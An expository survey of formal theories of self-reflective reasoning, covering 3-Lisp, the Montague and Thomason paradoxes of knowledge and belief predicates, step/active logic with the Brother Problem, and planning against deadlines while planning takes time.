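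Self-inspection lengthens the times a user's program measures, because each extra copy of the interpreter in the tower slows that program down. Des Rivières wrote that such slowdowns are typically measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose a task takes 2 seconds when G runs it directly and each copy makes it ten times slower. If the program inspects itself throughout and needs one copy, the clock shows 20 seconds. If it also inspects the inspecting procedure, the clock shows 200. Both readings are correct for the run measured, but they badly overstate how long the task takes without inspection.

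The program cannot simply divide by ten if G moves up and down the tower as needed, because part of the task then runs at full speed and part runs slowly. The environment and continuation do not record when G moved or when garbage collection paused the program.

The simpler scheme, in which G restarts the computation, can give a program the wrong time. To avoid repeating the computation's effects on the outside world, G records every interaction and replays it. Suppose the program reads a clock at 100 seconds, works for 3 seconds, reads 103, and then calls a reflective procedure. G starts again with one more copy of the interpreter and supplies the recorded readings, so the program again calculates that the work took 3 seconds. The second attempt took 30, and the true time is now 133. In a note on replaying, des Rivières remarked that the loss of speed would probably go unnoticed. An unnoticed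 delay would be a serious problem for a program that has to finish by 120 seconds.

Counting steps is more reliable. The number of expressions the interpreter processes at level 0 does not depend on how many copies lie between the program and G, as long as the counter ignores the work of the higher levels. But a step count does not give the time in seconds.

### A language without statements

A 3-Lisp program with such a counter can set a variable to 500, test whether the variable equals 500 and branch on the result, but it cannot assert that it has taken 500 steps. Smith conceded that 3-Lisp expressions have no assertional force, meaning that none of them is a claim that something is true. Unlike FOL, a 3-Lisp program therefore has no belief store and no sentences about itself from which to draw conclusions.

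For this reason, the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (Smith and des Rivières, 1983), a working draft, calls the language "utterly inadequate" as a formal model of reflective reasoning. It also criticizes the language's descriptions as too detailed. To discover a program's general method, a reflective procedure has to sift through countless details of spelling and syntax. The procedure also receives no account of what the program was trying to do, so the language does not meet McCarthy's requirement that a robot be able to observe its goals.

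Maes described an alternative, declarative reflection, in which the self-description consists of statements about the system, for example that its reasoning must stay within a certain time. The interpreter would have to find a way to satisfy these statements, which makes the causal connection much harder to achieve. Maes considered it an open question how far such systems could be built. Smith had spent most of the preceding years on MANTIQ, an ambitious language of this general kind, and had chosen LISP as a smaller case that he could work out in full.

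## A reasoner with a predicate for its own beliefs

A 3-Lisp program can inspect itself but cannot assert anything about what it finds. A reasoner that makes such assertions needs a symbol for what it knows. FOL had a similar symbol, THEOREM, but kept it in META, apart from the arithmetic that META described. A designer can instead put the symbol in the same language as the reasoner's other sentences. Let the predicate Know(x) mean that the reasoner knows the sentence that x names. Know applies to quotation names, as in Know("it is raining").

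Because x can be a variable, the reasoner can make general claims about its own knowledge. Bolander's doctoral thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks. A user asks it to put the striped block on the dotted one, but the robot has no information about a striped block. It should ask where the block is, and to do that it must recognise that no sentence it knows is about a striped block. Other claims of this kind are "some of my beliefs are false", "I have no contradictory beliefs" and "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do".

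However, a language that can express these thoughts can usually also express a sentence that leads the reasoner into contradiction.

### How to build a diagonal sentence

A diagonal sentence is equivalent to a claim about its own name. A reasoner can build one if it can describe the result of substituting one expression into another, even without a word like "this". Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, considered this ability essential to ordinary thought. People use it when they say they would have understood a sentence if the speaker had said "John" instead of "Mr. Smith".

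A simplified version of Perlis's construction uses a function called self. Given the name of a formula that contains the variable y, self returns the name of the sentence that results from replacing y with the formula's own quotation name. From "y is short", for example, it produces the name of the sentence: "y is short" is short. The construction has three steps:

1. Take the formula ¬Know(self(y)), where ¬ means "not".
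2. Replace y with the formula's own quotation name. The result is ¬Know(self("¬Know(self(y))")). Call this sentence D.
3. Work out what self("¬Know(self(y))") names. The function takes the formula from step 1 and replaces y with the formula's quotation name. That is what step 2 did, so the term names D.

D is therefore equivalent to ¬Know("D"), the statement that the reasoner does not know D. The construction resembles Kleene's method for writing a program that outputs its own text.

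Leaving self out of the vocabulary does not prevent this if the reasoner can do arithmetic. Gödel showed how to represent formulas as numbers and substitution as a calculation. His fixed point lemma then supplies a diagonal sentence for any predicate in the language. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow, 2025) states the lemma in full. Bolander pointed out that a predicate that picks out one particular sentence is also enough. For example, if a robot numbers its memory cells and stores only the sentence "I do not know any sentence in cell 17" in cell 17, that sentence is about itself.

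### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague derived a contradiction from two assumptions about knowledge:

- What the reasoner knows is true. For every sentence A, Know("A") → A.
- What the reasoner proves, it knows. Once it has proved A, it may infer Know("A").

The first assumption is a reflection principle. The second applies only to sentences that the reasoner has proved outright, so it does not imply that the reasoner knows every truth. The contradiction takes seven lines:

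1. D ↔ ¬Know("D"), by the construction of D.
2. Know("D") → D, by the first assumption.
3. Know("D") → ¬Know("D"), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬Know("D"), because a statement that implies its own negation is false.
5. D, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Know("D"), from line 5 by the second assumption.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The first five lines show, without contradiction, that D is true and that the reasoner cannot know it, although, as Bolander noted, a different agent can. The contradiction arises at line 6, because the reasoner can follow the same argument and so comes to know its conclusion. As with 5 = 9 in FOL, the robot could then prove anything, including both that the striped block is on the floor and that it is not.

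Weakening the second assumption may not be enough to avoid a contradiction. David Kaplan and Montague published a related contradiction in 1960. In Gorbow's statement of it, the contradiction arises even if the reasoner doesn't know everything it proves, as long as it knows each instance of the first assumption and whatever follows in arithmetic from a sentence it knows.

### Thomason's result for belief

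Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief has no reason to include the assumption that Bel("A") → A. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that trouble arises without it. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- Bel("Bel('A') → A"). The reasoner believes that if it believes A, then A is true.
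- Bel("A → B") → (Bel("A") → Bel("B")). It believes what follows from its beliefs by this one rule.
- Bel("A"), if A is a theorem of formal arithmetic.
- Bel("A") → Bel("Bel('A')"). This is positive introspection.
- ¬Bel("A and ¬A"). It does not believe contradictions.

No consistent theory can combine formal arithmetic with all five assumptions. Let E be a diagonal sentence equivalent to ¬Bel("E"). Arithmetic proves the equivalence, so the reasoner believes it. The reasoner also believes that if it believes E, then E is true. From these two beliefs it concludes, as in lines 3 and 4 above, that it does not believe E. That conclusion is equivalent to E, so the reasoner believes E and, by positive introspection, believes that it believes E. It therefore believes a contradiction, which the last assumption rules out. Perlis presented the result without the last assumption, in which case the reasoner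 believes every sentence.

This argument relies on the reasoner's confidence in its beliefs and doesn't require them to be true. Löb's theorem similarly limits when a theory can prove that whatever it proves is true. It is hard for a reasoner to give up this confidence one belief at a time. As Perlis observed, a reasoner can hardly believe that 1337 is prime and add that it isn't. It may suspect that some of its beliefs are false, but it cannot identify one, because it would stop believing any sentence it recognised as false.

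Another possible cause is the idealisation that the reasoner believes every theorem of arithmetic and draws every conclusion. *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief* (Cross, 2001) proves a similar result without assuming that belief is deductively closed or ideal in any other way. In a later version of the abstract, Cross acknowledged technical mistakes in four lemmas and a theorem, and referred readers to an erratum. If the corrected result stands, dropping the idealisation will not by itself solve the problem.

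### Replacing the predicate with an operator

Montague and Thomason both took their discoveries as a compelling reason to represent knowledge and belief with operators, according to *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010). An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and needs no quotation name for it. The robot can still write "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white block" and nest such claims to any depth. But it cannot write Know x with a variable x, so it cannot form D. The best-known modal logic of knowledge, S5, is consistent.

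The drawback is that the robot also loses its general thoughts about its beliefs, including "some of my beliefs are false". It can still say that, for every object, it does not know whether that object is on the striped block or whether the striped block is on that object. This expresses its ignorance of where the block is, but not of the block's weight, its owner or anything else.

Operators also usually lead to logical omniscience. In the standard semantics, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same situations, so an agent that knows one also knows the other. Logicians have found ways to avoid this, for example by adding impossible situations. A predicate avoids the problem because the designer can include one sentence among those the reasoner knows and leave out its equivalent.

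Bolander defended predicates in his thesis but later came to prefer operators. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, he said that operator logics avoid the paradoxes and often need less computation. He also argued that people may manage without unlimited self-reference. Children learn to reason about knowledge of knowledge at around age 4 and add a further level at around 7 or 8, while adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level. This evidence supports a limit on nesting more strongly than it supports giving up general claims, since "some of my beliefs are false" involves very little nesting and people understand it easily.

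### Perlis's objection to operators

Perlis argued that it is unfair to compare logics that treat belief as a predicate with operator logics, which are consistent because they cannot describe substitutions into their own sentences. The contradiction returns once operator logics are able to describe these substitutions.

To show this, Perlis added a substitution function and a truth predicate, True, to S5. An unrestricted truth predicate would cause a contradiction even without assumptions about knowledge, because it allows a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Perlis therefore used a restricted version that is consistent in ordinary first-order logic. In that version, True("A") is equivalent to A, except that sentences containing a direct denial of truth, ¬True, are treated differently.

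In the extended logic, "Know True(x)" can be used as the predicate Know(x), even though Know is still an operator. One can then build a diagonal sentence equivalent to "I do not know that this sentence is true". Because "know" stands between "not" and "true" in this sentence, the special treatment does not apply, and Montague's argument works almost unchanged.

Descriptions can also bring back self-reference, and with it the threat of paradox. Holliday and Pacuit studied a language with belief operators and phrases such as "the strangest proposition that Bob believes". That proposition could itself be about the strangest proposition that Bob believes, and so refer to itself.

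Perlis's proof depends on how he restricted truth. Gorbow describes a way, based on an idea of Saul Kripke's, to apply a knowledge operator to a truth predicate and avoid the contradiction by giving True weaker rules. Using an operator therefore does not guarantee consistency, but a richer language with an operator can still be consistent. This depends on what else the language can express, and especially on its rules for truth.

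### Keeping the predicate but limiting the assumptions

In 1988 Jim des Rivières, who had worked on 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque found a way to keep the predicate. The reasoner's language still contains D, but the assumptions about knowledge and belief apply only to "regular" sentences, in which Know always applies to the quotation of a regular formula and never to a bare variable. Regular sentences correspond to sentences of a logic with operators, and des Rivières and Levesque used a translation between the two to prove the restricted assumptions consistent.

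"There is a number that I know to be Mike's telephone number" is regular. D is not, because in D the predicate applies to self(...), which describes a sentence without quoting it. "Some of my beliefs are false" is not regular either. The reasoner can write this sentence down, unlike a reasoner with only an operator. But the assumption that whatever the reasoner knows is true does not apply to the sentence, so even if the reasoner knows it, it cannot conclude that some of its beliefs are false.

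In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus enlarged the safe class. They wanted to include general claims such as a user's belief that a computer system utters only what it believes. Their class, in Bolander's slightly simplified form, allows general claims as long as they are limited to regular sentences. The reasoner can now use "some of my regular beliefs are false". This sentence is not regular, so it is not one of the beliefs it describes and cannot refer to itself. For the same reason, the user's belief covers only the system's regular utterances. If the system announces that it has passed on everything it knows about trains, that is a general claim about its knowledge and is not regular, so the user has no assurance that the system believes it.

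Bolander extended the class again by looking at how the truth of one sentence depends on the truth of others. He drew a graph with arrows from Know("A") to A, from ¬A to A, and from a general claim to each of its instances. A sentence refers to itself if the arrows lead from it back to itself. The arrows from D lead back to D through a "not", so D would be true only if it were false.

A loop without a "not" is harmless. "I know something about love" might count as a sentence about love, in which case the arrows lead back to it, but no contradiction follows. Bolander therefore allowed Know(x), with a variable x, wherever it does not fall under a negation. Where Know(x) does fall under a negation, the claim must be limited to regular sentences, as in Morreau and Kraus's class. For all the sentences in Bolander's class, it is consistent to assume that the reasoner knows a sentence exactly when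 it is true, which is far more than any real reasoner needs.

Bolander also showed that this result cannot be extended much further. If the sentence "there is a sentence of kind A that I do not know" is the only sentence of kind A, it is true exactly when the reasoner does not know it. Adding the single assumption that the reasoner knows this sentence exactly when it is true leaves the theory with no model of the type Bolander used.

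These limits most affect thoughts about ignorance and error, because those thoughts contain "not". The robot can use "I know something about the striped block" without restriction, but it has to replace "I know nothing about the striped block" with "I know no regular sentence about the striped block". The restricted version is enough for the robot to decide to ask the user, since a sentence that gives the block's position is regular.

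### Revising what counts as true

Gorbow instead keeps one knowledge predicate for all sentences and states principles about all of them at once. The main change is to Montague's first assumption, Know("A") → A, which Gorbow replaces with the axiom that every sentence an agent knows is true. Here "true" is a separate predicate with its own rules. After proving True("A") in the theory, one may infer A, but the theory does not in general contain the implication True("A") → A. Line 2 of Montague's argument therefore becomes Know("D") → True("D"), and line 3 no longer follows.

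To prove the theory consistent, Gorbow used revision semantics, a method that Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently in 1982 for the predicate "true". It starts with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true. One works out which sentences would hold if the guess were right, takes those as the next guess, and repeats. In the simplest case, the reasoner knows whatever the current guess counts as true. "The cat is on the mat" gets the right value in the first round and keeps it, but the value of D changes every round. If the guess leaves D out, the reasoner does not know D, so D holds and goes into the next guess. The reasoner then knows D, so D fails and is left out of the guess after that.

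Any finite set of the theory's axioms holds from some round onward. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, no proof can end in a contradiction. But no round satisfies all the axioms together. The theory of truth that Gorbow uses is omega-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves that each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. The theory as a whole therefore cannot be true of the ordinary numbers. Gorbow defends its use on the grounds that each proof needs only a finite part of the theory, and that part can be true of them.

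The theory also cannot include positive introspection in its plain form. Suppose the reasoner knows D. By positive introspection, it knows that it knows D. But D implies that the reasoner does not know D, so it would know a contradiction, which is impossible because whatever it knows is true. Hence it does not know D. That proves D, so the reasoner knows D after all. Gorbow replaced the principle with a modified version that still yields many instances of the original.

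In return, the reasoner can use self-reference to define concepts such as common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Gorbow defines this with a self-referential formula, under which the members have common knowledge of A if each of them knows A and knows that they have common knowledge of A. A logic with operators needs extra machinery to express this definition. Such definitions would also be hard to use under an older repair, which gives the reasoner a numbered series of knowledge predicates and lets each apply only to sentences whose knowledge predicates have lower numbers.

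### A repair that goes out of date

Perlis also proposed a repair that separates Montague's two assumptions. The reasoner believes a sentence if its theory proves it, and knows a sentence if it believes it and the sentence is true. It therefore believes whatever it proves, and whatever it knows is true, but it cannot always show that it knows what it has proved, so line 6 no longer follows. The drawback is that, for a diagonal sentence such as E, the theory proves that the reasoner believes "E or not E" but not that the reasoner knows it.

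Perlis found another weakness in this repair. The definition of belief lists exactly which axioms and rules the reasoner uses, so if the reasoner learns something new and adds it as an axiom, "I believe" still refers to what the old theory could prove. Perlis called such theories static, and wanted a reasoner's general principles about belief to still hold when it gained new beliefs.

Some self-descriptions become false when the reasoner records them. "I have exactly two beliefs" does, as does META's report of its own largest step number, but "I have at least two beliefs" stays true. Perlis traced both this difficulty and the paradoxes to treating a sequence of reflections as a single timeless set of conclusions, and suggested that even timeless theories of belief should be designed with an underlying time sequence in mind.

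## Step logic, a logic with a clock inside it

Perlis and Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin built step logic, in which time passes as the reasoner thinks. In most logics, the axioms determine which sentences are theorems, regardless of when a prover finds them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, described this complete set of theorems as a "final tray" into which every conclusion eventually drops. A step-logic reasoner has no final tray because its beliefs change at every step, and it can lose beliefs as well as gain them. One of its beliefs always states the number of the current step. Their group at the University of Maryland later extended step logic and renamed it active logic.

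### Beliefs with dates

Now(i) means that the current step is i. K(i, x) means that the reasoner believed x at step i, where x is a quotation name. K resembles the predicate Know, except that every claim about belief carries a date. To get from step i to step i + 1, the reasoner applies seven rules to its beliefs at step i:

1. It reads the clock and adds Now(i + 1).
2. It adds any new observations.
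3. From A and "if A then C", it concludes C.
4. It applies general rules to particular cases. From "Tweety is a bird" and "all birds fly", it concludes that Tweety flies.
5. If x occurs within one of its beliefs but it does not believe x itself, it adds ¬K(i, x).
6. If it believes both A and ¬A, it adds Contra(i, A, ¬A).
7. It carries its beliefs forward, except for Now(i) and any pair that it has already marked as contradictory.

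If the reasoner also carried Now(10) forward, it would believe both Now(10) and Now(11) at step 11. FOL would have had the same problem if a clock had been attached to "now". The reasoner can safely keep ¬K(10, x) because that belief is dated. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis chose not to date ordinary beliefs such as x, because the reasoner would then need complicated rules to keep renewing them.

A reasoner that never receives an observation believes only what time it is, so its one belief at step 7 is Now(7). Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis proved that the belief store stays consistent at every step if all the observations are logical truths that do not contain Now. They also proved a soundness theorem, but it follows directly from their definition of a model, in which everything the reasoner believes at each step must be true. The theorem therefore doesn't show that those beliefs are true of the outside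 world. The reasoner's reports of what it doesn't know have better support, because rule 5 computes them from the belief store itself.

### Why self-knowledge comes a step late

Let B be the sentence "I have a brother", and suppose the reasoner does not believe B at step 10. Under rule 5, it records ¬K(10, B) at step 11. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered letting it record this at step 10 instead, and found two difficulties.

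The first is that the report changes the set it describes. The reasoner would have to gather its beliefs for step 10, scan them, and then add the result to the same set. It does not believe ¬K(10, B) before the addition but does afterwards, so "what the reasoner believed at step 10" has two meanings. If the scan also covers such reports, the reasoner finds ¬K(10, B) missing and records that it does not believe ¬K(10, B). But it is adding ¬K(10, B) at the same time, so the new report is false.

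A reasoner that works in real time can hold only finitely many sentences, but there are infinitely many that it does not believe at step 10. Even an oracle that could add all the correct reports to the set at once would have to add more than the reasoner can hold. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis concluded that the reasoner can know only what it did not believe a step ago, when it last scanned its beliefs. Smith had said much the same of a process that describes its own state.

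The delay removes the first difficulty but not the second, since infinitely many sentences were also missing from the reasoner's beliefs one step earlier. Rule 5 therefore covers only sentences that occur within the reasoner's current beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis used these to approximate the sentences the reasoner is aware of, explaining, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it."

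The case for the delay is strongest for reports about other reports. B is not about beliefs, so adding ¬K(10, B) at step 10 would not add B, and the report would remain true. A designer could therefore let the reasoner scan for sentences like B and record the results in the same step without creating a falsehood. But the scan would still take time, so a logic that counts time in steps has to include a step for it.

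### Moore's timeless reasoner

Robert Moore, at SRI International, had already modelled such reasoning without any delay. Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, introduced autoepistemic logic, which describes how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. The logic has a symbol L for "I believe". Given a set of premises, a set of beliefs E is acceptable if it consists of exactly the logical consequences of the following:

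- the premises;
- Lp, for every sentence p in E;
- ¬Lp, for every sentence p not in E.

Introspection is perfect here. For every sentence p, the agent believes either that it believes p or that it does not believe p. These beliefs need no dates because E never changes.

E appears in its own definition, so the definition can test a proposed set but gives no procedure for building one. Moore acknowledged in a later note, *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (1984), that this made it difficult to prove that acceptable sets exist. Sometimes none do, as when the only premise is "if I do not believe p, then p". If p is not in E, then ¬Lp is, and p follows, so p must be in E. If p is in E, then ¬Lp is not, and nothing else supports p, so p cannot be in E.

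A step-logic reasoner does reach an answer from its version of the premise, "if I did not believe p a step ago, then p". It holds this premise at step 10, records ¬K(10, p) at step 11, and concludes p at step 12. Rule 7 then preserves p indefinitely, even though the reasoner's only ground for p was that it had not believed p at step 10.

Moore's definition can also be too permissive. Given the premise "if I believe p, then p", it allows a set of beliefs in which the belief in p has no support except itself. A step-logic reasoner with the corresponding premise would never start to believe p. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue that Raymond Reiter's default logic, another formalism of the time, captures Moore's intuitions better than Moore's own logic.

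### The Brother Problem, step by step

Moore's best-known example is a person who reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know of one, so I have no brother." Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis gave their reasoner this principle, called the brother rule here: for every step x, if Now(x) and ¬K(x − 1, B), then ¬B. They also gave it the sentence "if P then B", where P could be "my parents have two sons". They ran three versions of the problem on a computer.

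In the first version, the reasoner receives only these two sentences, say at step 10. B occurs within both, but the reasoner does not believe B, so at step 11 it adds ¬K(10, B), along with Now(11). These additions satisfy the brother rule's conditions for x = 11, so at step 12 it concludes ¬B.

In the second version, the reasoner also receives B at step 10. Rule 5 no longer produces ¬K(10, B), so the brother rule never applies and the reasoner goes on believing that it has a brother.

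The third version supplies P instead of B. The reasoner now has the evidence for a brother but has not yet drawn the conclusion:

| Step | Main new beliefs | How the reasoner gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | P, "if P then B", the brother rule | Observation |
| 11 | B | From P and "if P then B" |
| 11 | ¬K(10, B) | B was missing at step 10 |
| 12 | ¬B | From the brother rule, Now(11) and ¬K(10, B) |
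| 13 | Contra(12, B, ¬B) | It believed both at step 12 |
| 14 | B, derived afresh | From P and "if P then B" |

The reasoner still holds both B and ¬B at step 13. Once it has recorded the contradiction, it carries neither forward to step 14. B returns at once because P still supports it. ¬B does not return, because the brother rule would now need ¬K(12, B), and the reasoner did believe B at step 12.

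In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis called the swamping problem. Their reasoner avoids it at steps 12 and 13 because it draws only finitely many conclusions per step, and none of its seven rules produces an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction. It can keep reasoning about other matters in the meantime.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis offered the third version as a case that a timeless logic could not handle, since the final tray would contain both B and ¬B. A tray that collected everything their reasoner ever concluded would contain both, but Moore's ideal agent never meets the contradiction. Since P implies B, it believes B from the start and has no reason to believe ¬B. The step-logic reasoner reaches the conflict only because it records that B is missing while it is still deriving B. A real program also takes time to draw conclusions,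 so it needs a way to recover from such conflicts.

### Contradictions that come back

The recovery in the third version depends on how the brother rule is worded. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tried another wording: for every x, if Now(x), then if ¬K(x − 1, B), then ¬B. The two wordings are equivalent in ordinary logic. In step logic, the new rule and Now(11) give the reasoner a separate belief at step 12, "if ¬K(10, B), then ¬B". The reasoner keeps this belief because it does not contain Now, and it also keeps ¬K(10, B), which is still true. It therefore concludes ¬B again at every step from 13 onwards, however much evidence it has for a brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis called this a dangling time parameter, because the number 10 is no longer tied to the current step, and they had no general remedy for it.

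Other contradictions come back because the reasoner still holds the beliefs that caused them. If it believes Q, "if Q then R" and "if Q then ¬R", it can drop R and ¬R, but it will soon derive both again. The reasoner can also keep a conclusion after dropping the mistaken belief it came from. If it derives Q from P and later observes ¬P, it drops both P and ¬P but keeps Q.

In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues dealt with both problems by storing every derivation of a belief with it. When two beliefs conflict, the reasoner marks both as distrusted, along with the beliefs it derived them from. It also distrusts any belief whose every derivation relies on a distrusted belief. If it has derived Q once from P and once from R, it keeps Q when it distrusts only P.

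They stated a theorem that such a reasoner eventually becomes free of direct contradictions if its observations end and do not concern distrust. A robot that keeps observing the world does not meet the first condition. The reasoner may also discard something true when it recovers from a contradiction. If it observes P and later ¬P, it permanently loses both, although one of them must be true.

### Two problems with a moving "now"

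A reasoner that acts needs rules about what to do now. *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* (Ismail and Shapiro, 2000) describes two difficulties with such rules, found during work on Cassie, an agent that controls a robot, remembers what has happened and converses in English. Cassie has a pointer called NOW, which moves to a new time whenever she acts. The pointer is not a term in her logic, so her sentences can name particular times but cannot refer to "whatever time it is when I use this rule".

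Suppose Cassie should leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. If her rule is "for any time t, when the alarm sounds at t, leave", she will also leave if someone tells her that the alarm sounded yesterday. If the programmer writes the current value of NOW into the rule, the rule applies only to the moment Cassie learned it. Ismail and Shapiro called this the problem of the unmentionable now.

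They considered adding a predicate for the current time, much like Now(i), and rejected it. If Cassie learns at noon that John believes it is noon, and keeps that sentence unchanged, by three o'clock the sentence describes a different belief. She would have to keep revising such sentences, and would lose correct information about the past. Step logic avoids part of this problem, because the reasoner discards Now(12) at step 13 and can keep K(12, Now(12)) as a record. But rule 7 discards only bare clock readings, so a sentence reporting John's belief in Now(12) would survive and mislead the reasoner, much as a dangling time parameter does.

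Ismail and Shapiro leave time out of the rule, which becomes "when the alarm sounds, leave". The program that applies Cassie's rules supplies the current time when it applies this one. If she is told about yesterday's alarm, the program finds that the time does not match NOW and does nothing. The drawback is that this check takes place in the program and not in sentences that Cassie can reason about. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had considered a special inference rule for the Brother Problem and decided against it for this reason, although they thought it would be safer.

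The other difficulty is the fleeting now. Cassie wants to cross the street if the walk light is on, so at time t1 she asks herself whether it is on at t1. She has to turn her head to find out, and this moves NOW to t2. She sees that the light is on at t2, but her question was about t1, so she has no answer and stays on the kerb.

People avoid this problem because "now" can cover periods of different lengths. Someone can say "I am now sitting in my office" and "I am now working on my PhD" at the same moment. Ismail and Shapiro sketched a version of Cassie with a stack of nows, in which longer periods contain shorter ones. When she turns her head, the short now moves, but the longer now, in which she is deciding whether to cross, stays the same. She sees the light during a short now, assumes it was on throughout the longer one, and crosses. That assumption can be wrong if the light changes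 quickly. Ismail and Shapiro left open exactly when Cassie should switch between longer and shorter nows.

### A modal version and thoughts that last several steps

The Maryland group also produced a modal version of active logic, in which belief is an operator, and proved it complete, meaning that its rules can derive every sentence that is true in all of its models. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had proved a different kind of completeness for the original logic, and only for a very simple reasoner that deduces tautologies. They showed that an outside observer's theory can determine, for every step and every sentence, whether that reasoner believes the sentence at that step. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues described a modal semantics that comes closer to representing how beliefs develop in real time, but it still attributes many beliefs to a reasoner before the reasoner could have derived them.

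An active-logic reasoner draws all its immediate conclusions at every step. *Diasynchronic Logic* (Brody and Perlis, 2022) extends this approach and describes an agent that has one thought at a time, each of which can take many steps to form. One language describes the thoughts, and another controls how the agent produces them, including when each thought begins and ends. The agent can change when a thought ends while it is still in progress.

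This allows a thought to describe itself correctly. In one example, the agent forms the sentence "This sentence lasts 3 timesteps":

1. At step 0, the agent begins the sentence with a blank in place of the number. It also starts a calculation that will subtract the sentence's first step from its last.
2. At step 1, the blank is still empty. A rule forbids the agent to finish a sentence that contains a blank, so it postpones the end.
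3. At step 2, with the end now set for step 3, the calculation gives 3 and the agent fills in the blank.
4. At step 3, the sentence ends.

The sentence is about a period that is still going on, so the agent can describe its present thought without waiting for the next one. At the level of single steps, the agent still needs time to compute the number, and it can't finish the sentence unless that calculation finishes.

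In another example, the agent counts people as they enter a room. It has a rule that a thought lasting more than 20 steps is taking too long, so it stops counting and concludes that there are at least 11 people. It can use that conclusion to decide whether the room is over capacity. Brody and Perlis had not yet implemented the logic or fully worked out its semantics, and they thought it was unlikely to be sound or complete.

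### Steps are not seconds

The limit of 20 steps is useful only if the agent knows roughly how long a step takes. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, the University of Maryland group's introduction to its work, suggests thinking of a step as very fast, perhaps 0.1 seconds. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues gave an example with one-second steps. A robot wakes at 8 am, at step 0, and has the rule that it should eat at noon. Noon is four hours away, so the robot eats at step 4 × 60 × 60 = 14,400. But if its steps average 1.25 seconds, it reaches that step after five hours and eats at 1 pm.

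Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues assumed for simplicity that every inference takes the same time, and left relaxing this assumption to future work. The assumption is doubtful for step logic itself, because each step usually takes longer as the belief store grows. In the table for the first version of the Brother Problem, the store grows from three sentences to six and then to ten in two steps, mostly because the reasoner records more things it does not know. The researchers noted that when a reasoner records its own beliefs in this way, its store is always finite but may grow exponentially. Even the simple reasoner that deduces tautologies soon had so many theorems that it severely slowed the IBM PC-AT they ran it on.

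Suppose the length of a step grows evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds over 1,000 steps. The average is 0.2 seconds, so the 1,000 steps take 200 seconds. A reasoner that counts its steps correctly but assumes each takes 0.1 seconds will estimate that only 100 seconds have passed. Earlier, when 100 seconds have passed, it has completed about 618 steps and estimates that it has been working for 62 seconds.

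Unequal steps can also invalidate inferences about other reasoners. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues used active logic to solve a puzzle about three wise men who sit one behind another. A king places a card behind each man and tells them that at least one card is white. The man at the back can see the other two cards, the man in the middle can see only the front man's, and the front man can see none. Each must announce the colour of his card as soon as he knows it. Nobody speaks, and the front man eventually works out that his card is white.

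The man at the back would have known at once that his own card was white if he had seen two black cards in front of him. Because he is silent, the others know that at least one of their cards is white. The man in the middle would then have known that his own card was white if the front man's were black, but he is silent too. In the formal solution, the front man concludes at step 17 that his own card is white. The solution assumes that all three men think at the same speed. If the man in the middle took three times as long over each step, his silence might mean only that he had not finished thinking.

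A reasoner can correct its estimates by reading a real clock and treating the readings as observations. It should record the step at which it took each reading, as in "the clock showed 200 seconds at step 1,000". In the example with lengthening steps, the clock shows about 197 seconds at step 990 and 200 at step 1,000. The reasoner can work out that its steps now take about 0.3 seconds each, and estimate that another 100 will take 30 seconds. If the steps keep lengthening at the same rate, those 100 will take 31 seconds. A reasoner that has to plan before a deadline needs such estimates.

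## Planning against a deadline when planning takes time

In the Nell and Dudley problem, Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and Dudley must work out how to save her and do it before a train arrives. The longer he plans, the less time he has to act. Drew McDermott first used this problem to discuss reasoning under time pressure, and the Maryland group that developed step logic adopted it. *Stop the World—I Want to Think* (Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller, 1991) called Dudley's task "reasoning in time about one's own reasoning in time" and argued that planning is itself an action, because it takes time and is partly under the planner's control. Most planning programs of the period instead treated planning as something that happened before the action, and assumed that nothing changed in the meantime.

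### Charging planning time to the plan

Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues, in *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then*, described a planner in active logic that takes Dudley's part. As in step logic, a belief Now(i) gives the current step. The program starts from the goal and works backwards, adding the actions that each later action requires. At every step it also computes a "working estimate of time" for the plan, which has two parts:

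- the time needed to carry out the actions already in the plan;
- the time needed to finish specifying them. By default, this is one step to break an action into simpler ones and another to fix when it starts and ends.

The program treats a plan as feasible if the current step plus the working estimate does not exceed the deadline. Otherwise it freezes the plan, which means it stops refining the plan but may return to it later. Time spent planning counts against the plan because it brings the current step closer to the deadline.

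In the simplest test, Nell is 30 paces away, each pace takes one step, and the train will arrive at step 50:

| Step | What the estimate covers | Working estimate | Step plus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pulling Nell off the tracks | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Untying her as well | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | Planning the run, but not yet its length | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | The 30 paces of the run | 38 | 43 |
| 8 | The rest of the plan, with the run under way | 35 | 43 |
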